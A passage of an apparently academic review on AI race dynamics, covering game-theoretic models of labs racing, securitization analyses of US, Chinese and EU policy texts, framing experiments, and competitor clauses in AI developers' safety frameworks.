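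Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build the technology, and why some ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve each firm of the pressure to keep up. Anthropic made a similar collective action argument when it gave up its pause commitment.

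The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to put numbers on that pressure. Three labs decide how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that slows down lowers the danger to everyone but also its own odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated danger before a lab will accept it:

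Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. With three labs, Gan's values give about 8.3 percent a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 points. A rule binding all the labs would require only r, or 0.25 percent, because no lab gains on another when they all slow down together.

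In this example, the racing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted κ until the labs chose to race at that speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show that labs will race. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

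The results on partial measures are more relevant to safety commitments. If one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the industry gets 27 percent of the benefit it would get from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, because in their model a credible promise to go slowly leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, however, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up when the prize is small enough relative to what every surviving lab keeps.

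Requiring more safety work has a similar limit. Gan considers the White House pledge of September 2026, which provides for audits but does not limit speed. If the pledge led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs would use the extra protection to race faster. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

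Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead firms either to release a product prematurely or to hold it back and learn from a rival's experience with its own. Premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more similar.

### When rivals can afford to wait

In a one-off race, a team that slows down has no way to reward a rival for doing the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. Danger arises only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Whether the firms race depends on how the danger of racing compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at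 which its rival's progress lowers them.

Below the lower cut-off, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Above the higher one, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium. Between them, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, racing against a rival that never stops is worth slightly more to the leading firm than slowing down (0.3448 versus 0.3396), so it keeps racing. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, both firms would do better with restraint.

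In this middle range, emergency framing has a role that it lacks in the 2013 model. The claim that "our competitors will not wait" can lead firms to race even if it doesn't make defeat look any worse. If both firms believe it, racing becomes the sensible choice for each, and their behaviour then seems to confirm the claim.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information from that of the 2013 model. In their model, secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide a new system for longer can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information only to decide how far to cut safety. When teams choose repeatedly, they can also use it to catch a rival that breaks a commitment.

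Even a monitored agreement to pause development may hold only for a limited time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), two countries pause development while their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need a year to reach the halted leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it cheated after two years. The agreement holds for almost 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost the two sides more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months.

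Other researchers question whether winning is worth so much. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it also risks war between great powers and loss of control of the AI. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but fears that the other will not. The usual alternative is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma model, partly because one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

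Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad a loss of control must seem before states prefer to pause. Two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If the states are evenly matched and moderately uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable once C exceeds about 0.76. Once C exceeds about 2.2, a state should pause even if its rival races.

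These values convert to enmity on the 2013 scale by the formula e = 1/(1 + C). A C of 0.76 gives an enmity of 0.57, and a C of 2.2 gives about 0.31. Enmity therefore depends on how bad a rival's victory seems compared with a disaster, so warnings about the rival raise it and warnings about AI itself lower it.

Roussel and his co-authors note that states act on the danger they perceive, and the co-authors think this perceived danger is rising. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters, summits and President Biden's now-rescinded executive order on AI. But one can't tell from public concern how a government weighs catastrophe against losing the race.

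### What the models leave open

All of these models assume that people respond to incentives roughly as the equations require. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

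The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because the main estimate for race position only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113).

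People often took risks in this game although nobody told them their survival was at stake, which supports the view that competition alone can weaken safety. But a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone. The players were also not executives running companies. Because the researchers did not vary how they described the opponent, the experiment cannot show whether harsher language would have led to more unsafe choices.

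The models also treat each lab or state as a single decision-maker, with no board, legislature or workforce to persuade. They can explain why a chief executive would want to drop a safety commitment, but not how the executive gets others to agree.

Rivalry and framing lead to different predictions. If rivalry is enough, a developer's safeguards should weaken as its lead shrinks, whatever its leaders say. If framing has an effect of its own, safeguards should also weaken when leaders start describing a rival's victory as a catastrophe, even if the lead stays the same. Testing this would require measuring enmity inside a company or government before and after such a change in language. So far, the modellers have assumed their values for enmity (e).

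## What studies of texts find about AI described as a threat

What people say about a rival's victory may affect how bad it seems to a government or company. Several researchers have read speeches, strategies and company submissions to find out who describes AI as a threat, what they say is in danger and what they want done about it.

Studies of texts can show which arguments are used and by whom, but not that an argument caused a decision. Officials may choose a policy first and find reasons for it later, and companies may repeat whatever language the current administration favours.

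### Threats and risks in American documents

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages using 30 codes, such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

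Studies of texts about AI distinguish two ways of treating it as a security matter. In threat-based securitization, a speaker names an enemy that endangers something's survival and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy. In risk-based securitization, a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins.

In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the researchers counted 696 references to China. Militarization made up 10.7 percent of the codes they assigned to its text, and regulation made up 3.3 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.6 percent and regulation 20.3 percent.

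Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's job explains much of this, since a defence commission can be expected to write about defence. The party in power may also matter, as most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term. The researchers consider this inconclusive, partly because an order he issued in 2020 mostly used the language of risk.

Biden's order described AI as a danger to national security and, in response, required developers to report on their training and test results. Calling AI a security issue can therefore lead to more safety requirements as well as fewer. Regulators of medicines and aircraft make similar demands without anyone declaring an emergency.

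The researchers picked government texts that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the percentages cannot show how common such language is in the American debate as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Automation*, a similar analysis of 44 academic, policy and media documents from 2019 to 2025, found three main patterns, one of which was presenting AI as an opportunity.

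### Two rival emergencies

Some speakers warn that their country will lose to an adversary, and others warn that humanity will lose control of AI. In the American texts, the two warnings differ in almost every part of the securitizing move.

| | Losing to an adversary | Losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The United States or the "free world" | Humanity |
| Source of the danger | China, or another rival that gets advanced AI first | Advanced AI itself, or careless development of it |
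| Main speakers | Security commissions, politicians, AI companies | Scientists, safety organisations, some of the same companies |
| Audience | Federal officials and legislators | Governments of all the major powers, and the public |
| Measures demanded | Faster development, fewer rules, protection against theft | Safety research, international agreements, sometimes a pause |

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, quotes Senate testimony from July 2023 in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to American national security from AI within two to three years. Such a warning could justify strict rules, but Amodei also argued against the most drastic one, a pause in American development, saying it would hand power to adversaries.

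### The Paris speech and the Action Plan

The best-known statement of the case against safety rules is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories. He added that this did not mean all safety concerns should "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) quotes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

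Abiri places national security at the centre of Vance's speech. Vance warned that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies, intelligence services and surveillance, and he cautioned European allies against working with them. But he also warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", which is an ordinary economic concern rather than a threat to a country's survival.

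The speech was an incomplete securitizing move because Vance complained about regulation in general and his listeners in Paris had no authority over American policy. It also could not have caused the main American policy change of that winter, because Trump had already rescinded Biden's order in January.

Company submissions to the US government are better evidence of an attempt to persuade decision-makers. In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, and Abiri examines the replies from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state AI laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also pointed to China's progress and wanted the government to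 remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it asked that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

OpenAI's submission comes closest to a full securitizing move, since the company named a rival, a date and the rules that stood in the way. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make the same request. Even without a Chinese competitor, a company that sells one product nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

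Abiri calls the argument behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that each month gained helps national security more than the risk from forgoing oversight harms it, so safety rules should wait until the country has secured its lead. This makes sense only if the lead can last, the rules would delay development enough to matter, and the benefits of being first exceed the dangers of hasty deployment.

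Abiri disputes all three assumptions. He challenges the first with a public ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. But a supporter of racing could instead conclude that a country with such a small lead cannot risk any delay. Abiri chose his texts to illustrate an argument, so readers cannot tell from them how many companies asked for lighter rules without mentioning China.

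In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that talk of both an arms race and existential danger has let AI companies decide how much risk the public should bear, a decision they say belongs to democratic institutions. Older industries express their risk thresholds as numbers. For example, at the strictest of four standard levels for safety-critical equipment, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. But the AI developers' documents that Khlaaf and Myers West examine include promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability.

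Khlaaf and Myers West also point out that American engineers developed methods for setting such limits during the nuclear arms race. One pioneer, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the Manhattan Project and still proposed an upper limit on deaths from nuclear power. This suggests that rivalry doesn't always lower safety standards. However, Starr's limit applied to power stations, and building those carelessly gave a country little military advantage. Khlaaf and Myers West argue from examples and do not compare standards before and after talk of a race began. That comparison would be difficult because, as they note, governments have never agreed on risk thresholds for AI.

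### *Situational Awareness* and its critics

Abiri's point about short-lived leads is weaker if a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress years of progress into a much shorter time, leading to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. He thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons.

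In its strongest form, his argument is about safety as well as power. If the United States is barely ahead of China when AI begins to improve itself, it will have to rush through the most dangerous period. With a comfortable lead, it could slow down to make the systems safe. Protecting model weights from theft is then a safety measure, because a stolen model would erase the lead. The 2013 race model supports this part of his case, since a leader in that model can take more precautions as its lead grows.

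Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify Aschenbrenner's essay as threat-based securitization at the national level. He presents the "free world" as what must be protected, the United States as its representative, and China as the main threat. In most technical and scientific texts, they found that writers wanted to protect humanity as a whole instead. Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. He discusses the danger of losing control of AI, but treats winning the race as a condition for dealing with it.

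Critics who apply securitization theory to the essay think it could help create the race it describes. Aschenbrenner assumes that a government with a comfortable lead would use it to slow down. But officials who have accepted that national survival depends on AI supremacy may not feel safe however large their lead is. The United States continued the Manhattan Project even after Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed. The critics also object that he dismisses a pause with hardly any argument. If superintelligence would require an enormous government project, as he suggests, states could avoid it by not funding one.

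Katzke and Futerman warn that a race could end in war. Their warning follows from his own premise about nuclear weapons, since a country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to attack first. For the same reason, both countries might prefer to agree that neither will build the system.

The critics, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, draw on Nathan Sears's 2023 dissertation, which examined attempts to get states to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all humanity. By their account, Sears found that the attempts failed mainly because rival great powers put national security first. They add that national and global security do not always conflict. For example, stronger protection of American model weights would keep the weights from terrorists as well as from China. The United States also gave up its biological weapons for national security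 reasons, before states negotiated a treaty banning such weapons.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that he makes factual claims about the speed of progress and the behaviour of states, and that one cannot refute a forecast by pointing out that people might react badly to it.

It is hard to know how much Aschenbrenner's essay influenced policy. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The strong resemblance to the essay does not establish that the commissioners got the idea from it.

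### The extinction statement

The most widely quoted warning about losing control of AI is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It states that lowering the chance of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", and puts this danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

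Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the statement as a threat-based macrosecuritization because the signers warn of human extinction and compare AI to nuclear war. That label seems too strong. The statement mentions no enemy or deadline, and "a global priority" could mean anything from a research budget to a worldwide ban, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it, including executives who went on building the technology. In an open letter two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had been much more specific, demanding a six-month pause in training.

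Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024, also warned of existential risks. They called for technical research and international governance, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify their statements as risk-based.

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In their review *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite this as a sign that stories of catastrophic AI were already shaping policy. Von der Leyen had a more suitable audience than Vance did in Paris, because the Parliament was negotiating the EU's AI Act and could pass or reject it. But she asked it only to adopt an ordinary law quickly. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the extinction statement, so the warning may have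 added urgency but cannot be why the law was proposed.

Bareis and his co-authors doubt that the extinction warning deserves so much attention. In 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, they found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points and descriptions of machines as if they had human minds. Few of the papers considered the infrastructure AI needs or the power of the companies that own it. Critics of the warning fear that it draws money and regulation away from present harms, such as monopolies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

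The review is less damaging to the warning than it may seem. It left out blogs, books and commentaries, where it acknowledges most of the debate takes place, so it did not assess some of the most influential arguments. Its search for papers also dates from September 2024, before the results of several companies' tests for biological weapons risks became ambiguous in 2025.

### China, Europe and the meaning of safety

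In China, it is mainly the state that presents AI as a security matter. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government does this to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. These audiences are receptive because of old anxieties about technological weakness and the security of the regime. Zeng warns that the approach could turn China inward and damage the AI industry it is meant to help.

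The Chinese case also shows that one government can use security to justify both looser and tighter rules. According to Abiri, the final version of China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement, and scholars have linked this leniency to the race with the United States. But the government kept its security assessments and content controls. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, traces Chinese regulation of generative AI to a different fear, that American chatbots could weaken the Communist Party's ideological control.

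*Securitising AI* examines surveillance systems and the policing of major events, as well as speeches, in the Gulf states of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It describes "routine exceptionality", in which predictive policing and biometric surveillance become part of everyday government. The Paris School studies this kind of gradual change.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used statistics to compare official policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases along each text and recorded which terms fell inside it together. To find the terms most closely tied to "safety", they calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information of each pair:

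NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x, y).

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The result is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if neither appears without the other.

In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517). In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies a product, the United States tries to make a system reliable, and China manages a technology that might disturb social order. Governments that sign a shared promise of "AI safety" could therefore mean different things by it.

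The American result is based on very little text. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, and a word used once will fall inside 15 successive windows, so each word seems to have occurred just once in the text that Guo and Zhang processed. The European result is firmer, since "health" appears in 975 windows.

Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI, but their findings look more like ordinary regulation. The most influential terms in the networks concern conformity assessments in Europe, education and employment in the United States, and content labelling in China. "Threat" is not among the 20 terms closest to "safety" in the American texts. Officials may still speak of an emergency in public while writing laws in administrative language.

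### Whether the description is accurate

A warning can be a securitizing move and also be true. OpenAI's date of 2030, for example, has a basis in China's 2017 national AI plan, which set that year as the target for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. In a separate article in *International Affairs*, Zeng (2025) disputes a stronger claim popular in Washington, that China has already overtaken the United States. He finds that Chinese strategists admire American leadership in AI and talk mostly about catching up.

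Floyd argues that even when a warning is accurate, extraordinary measures are justified only if they are proportionate and likely to work better than milder ones. These conditions apply equally to banning advanced AI and to dropping a safety test.

The accuracy of a warning is also hard to judge because the warning can cause what it predicts, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that American companies address their race rhetoric to officials in Washington, but people in Beijing hear it too. If Chinese leaders believe that the country left behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they have a strong reason to catch up or to stop the leader.

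## Experiments on emergency and race language

Researchers can test whether a warning changes people's minds by describing the same problem differently to similar groups and comparing their answers. In *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson (2017) urged scholars to run such experiments, which they thought could help explain why some securitizing moves succeed and others fail.

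### Tests of securitization theory

Ten years earlier, in *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects* (2007), Vultee gave 151 American journalism students news articles about terrorism and immigration. Each student read some articles that presented the issue as an imminent threat to society and others that did not. The students then rated whether the situation threatened "our way of life", whether the government could handle it and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Vultee combined the answers into one score, which he called trust in government.

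The threatening articles raised this score among students who already supported the government but had no effect on its opponents. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but small, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in scores. The threatening articles did not make readers more anxious, which is odd if fear is what persuades people. Because Vultee combined the three ratings, his main result doesn't show whether students accepted extraordinary measures or only felt more confident in the government.

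In *Securitization through the schoolbook*, Ide, Detges and Leimeister (2019) gave 359 German pupils, aged 14 to 19, schoolbook passages about climate change. Within each class, some pupils read about everyday remedies, such as turning off lights, and others read about a security risk that would probably lead to mass migration and violent conflict. Those who read about the security risk were 16 percent more likely to call action "very urgent" (95 percent confidence interval, 5 to 26 percent).

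But there was only weak evidence that the alarming text directly made pupils more willing to change their own lives, accept stricter laws or support German interference in countries that failed to protect the climate. In a further analysis, Ide and his co-authors found signs that a greater sense of urgency increased support for lifestyle changes and stricter laws, though they call the estimates imprecise. The analysis assumes that the texts influenced support only by changing how urgent the problem seemed, which is doubtful because the everyday text directly encouraged pupils to change their habits. The two texts also contained different information, so the experiment did not test wording alone.

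Part of the explanation may be that fear can reduce support for a proposal. McGillen (2021), in *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, concluded from four experiments that securitizing moves work best when they arouse fear and then reduce it. When a message left people afraid, they reacted more defensively and supported the proposed response less. This fits the older theory's view that a speaker has to offer a way out as well as a threat. A leader who says that dropping a test will keep the country safe is offering a way out. Some of McGillen's conclusions rest on changes in fear that the experimenter did not fully control, so the people who calmed down may have differed from the others in other ways. To McGillen's surprise, existential fear, which the thesis links to thoughts of death, made no difference.

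The speaker can also matter. In *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) showed 1,850 people an appeal about climate change that stressed threats to either the environment or American national security, and attributed it to Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, military officials or climate scientists. Naming Republican or military leaders could make the appeal more effective, possibly because people do not expect them to campaign on climate change. Similarly, an AI executive known for caution might be more persuasive when asking to drop a safety test than one who had always opposed the test.

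Precise figures seem to help less. Baele, Coan and Sterck (2017), in *Security through numbers*, found that numbers strengthened a security message only under very specific circumstances, and even then the effect was ambiguous. A date such as 2030, which appears in OpenAI's submission to the White House, may therefore add little persuasive force by itself.

### The words "emergency" and "crisis"

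Climate researchers have tested emergency wording more directly, because news organisations began replacing "climate change" with "climate emergency" and "climate crisis". *Upping the ante* (Feldman and Hart, 2021) compared the three terms in mock Twitter posts shown to more than 2,300 people, according to Grist. The posts described the effects of climate change, what people were doing about it, or both.

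The choice of term did not change how engaged people were with climate change. The subject of the post had more influence. Posts about the effects of climate change made people more afraid and less hopeful than posts about actions, and weakened their belief that anything could be done. However, each person saw only a few words on one occasion. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), Feldman and Hart did not measure long-term exposure, which might build support for action or cause some people to disengage.

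Other results are also discouraging for people who want to use stronger words. Grist mentions a 2020 study in Taiwan in which "climate crisis" backfired among conservatives. *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action* (Young, 2025) describes later research on whether more startling terms make people more willing to act, which found that "climate crisis" does not.

Changing the reason for a policy is a stronger test than changing one word. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked people in six European countries to judge identical policies, presented either as ways to limit climate change or as ways to secure energy supplies. On average, the reason made no significant difference to support, but its effect varied with the crisis people considered most important. A frame can therefore change some groups'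 support even when its average effect is near zero, and a speaker who needs only a few votes may care more about those groups than about the average.

No participant in these climate experiments was asked to set aside a rule they had already accepted. The experiments suggest that calling something an emergency has little effect by itself, but in a full securitizing move the speaker also identifies an obstacle and asks someone to remove it.

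### Warnings that AI could end humanity

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the extinction warning draws attention away from present harms, as its critics fear. Among the 10,800 participants, those who read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, and still ranked them above existential risk. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present ones.

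Hoes does not seem to have been looking for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement, which called the existential warnings "sci-fi doom", and argues that any bias she had would have worked against the finding. The experiment weakens the critics' claim about public attention, but they also worry about money and regulation. Although readers can easily worry about two problems at once, legislatures have limited time, and research money spent on one problem is unavailable for another.

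The extinction warning may also be a poor way to win support for restraint. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when speakers emphasise nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. The researchers work for organisations involved in advocacy and campaigning, so they were looking for messages that mobilise the public. An extinction warning that fails to do this could still persuade a minister.

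### Talk of a race with China

A 2019 experiment tested race language more directly. GovAI, a research group then based at Oxford, describes it in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 American participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The control group read nothing more. A second group also read an article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The other two groups also read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

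Everyone then judged two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

The appeal to stay ahead of China barely changed people's answers. The article quoting Musk, which warned about a race, reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but the one quoting Hawking, which also appealed to common humanity, had little effect. The difference between the two articles could come from the speakers, the wording or chance, since the researchers compared three messages on two questions.

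A larger limitation is that even the control group read that a race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only what an extra paragraph adds for people who have just read about a race, not how race language compares with no mention of one. Participants also did not have to choose between winning and keeping a particular safety rule.

Many respondents saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. GovAI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.05 between support for the two, so people who wanted more military investment were almost as likely as others to want cooperation. Among those who read the article quoting Musk, the correlation was −0.12, still very weak. Race language could therefore raise support for investment without lowering support for safety standards, unless the speaker also convinced people that they had to choose between the two.

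Recent surveys suggest that Americans still want both AI leadership and AI safety. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a 0-to-10 scale. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called being the AI leader important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most American voters asked to choose in an April 2026 poll preferred stricter rules, even if China might take the lead.

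In March 2025, the same firm had asked 2,299 voters a milder version of the question, about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority also favored stricter rules. These were separate polls a year apart, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of mentioning China. But the results suggest that reminding voters of a rival is not enough to turn most of them against regulation.

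*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to an experimental test of the trade-off. The researchers varied the features of proposed AI regulations and asked people in seven countries to judge them. People generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, although the result for China was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). But innovation is a much milder competing goal than national survival, and the researchers did not vary how they described a rival. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries about military AI, examined differences in lethality and automation and did not test race language either.

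### The people who can waive a rule

These studies measured the opinions of students, pupils and the general public, none of whom can waive an AI developer's safety commitment. The people who can may think differently, so a public preference for strict rules may be a poor guide to what they decide. In 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an AI order hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). He issued a slightly weaker version two weeks later.

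Directors and officials differ from survey respondents in ways that could make emergency framing either weaker or stronger. They may know how far behind a rival really is, and they can question the speaker, ask for other evidence and hear colleagues object. Many have heard the race argument for years, so another speech may have little effect on them.

On the other hand, directors may own shares, owe their seats to the chief executive or already believe that their company must win. If Vultee's result applies to them, an emergency claim would work best on these sympathetic listeners. Directors also have to defend their decisions to others, so an emergency claim could be useful even to a director it does not frighten, because it supplies a respectable reason for a choice the director already prefers. A survey that measured only fear or belief would not detect this use of the claim.

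A better experiment would present the same safety rule, with and without an emergency frame, to people who have the power to waive such rules. Participants could include company directors, members of internal safety committees and officials who approve tests. Each would read a file about a model that has reached a dangerous capability threshold. The company's policy forbids release until safeguards are ready, which will take eight weeks, but the chief executive wants to release the model now.

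The researchers would randomly vary two things. An independent assessment would put the nearest rival two weeks behind in half the files and six months behind in the other half. Separately, half the participants would read a request that mentioned only lost customers and revenue. The rest would read the same request with an added warning that a rival's victory would threaten the country's survival and that this was the last chance to prevent it. Participants would then keep the rule, waive it or choose a milder option, such as a limited release to a few trusted customers.

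If more people waived the rule after reading the warning, with the rival equally far behind in both cases, emergency framing would have an effect of its own. If only the rival's position mattered, competition would be the better explanation. The warning might also work only when the rival was close, and then neither explanation would be enough alone. Asking participants to write a justification for their board or minister would help show whether they believed the warning or merely found it convenient.

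Recruiting enough participants would be difficult. Suppose that 30 percent would waive the rule after the commercial request and 50 percent after the emergency version. By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 190 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the emergency version raised the share only to 40 percent, they would need more than 700. A war game in which participants deliberated in groups would be closer to how boards decide, but it would need several times as many people because each group would produce only one decision.

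## Competitor clauses in company safety frameworks

A chief executive who wants to relax a safety rule has less persuading to do if the rule already contains an exception. Several AI developers have written competitor clauses, which are exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six considered how their models' risks compared with those of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

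Most of these provisions date from 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks, and both added one that year. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, and each included some comparison with what was already available.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* a "living document". The second version (OpenAI, 2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and it needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or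 if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

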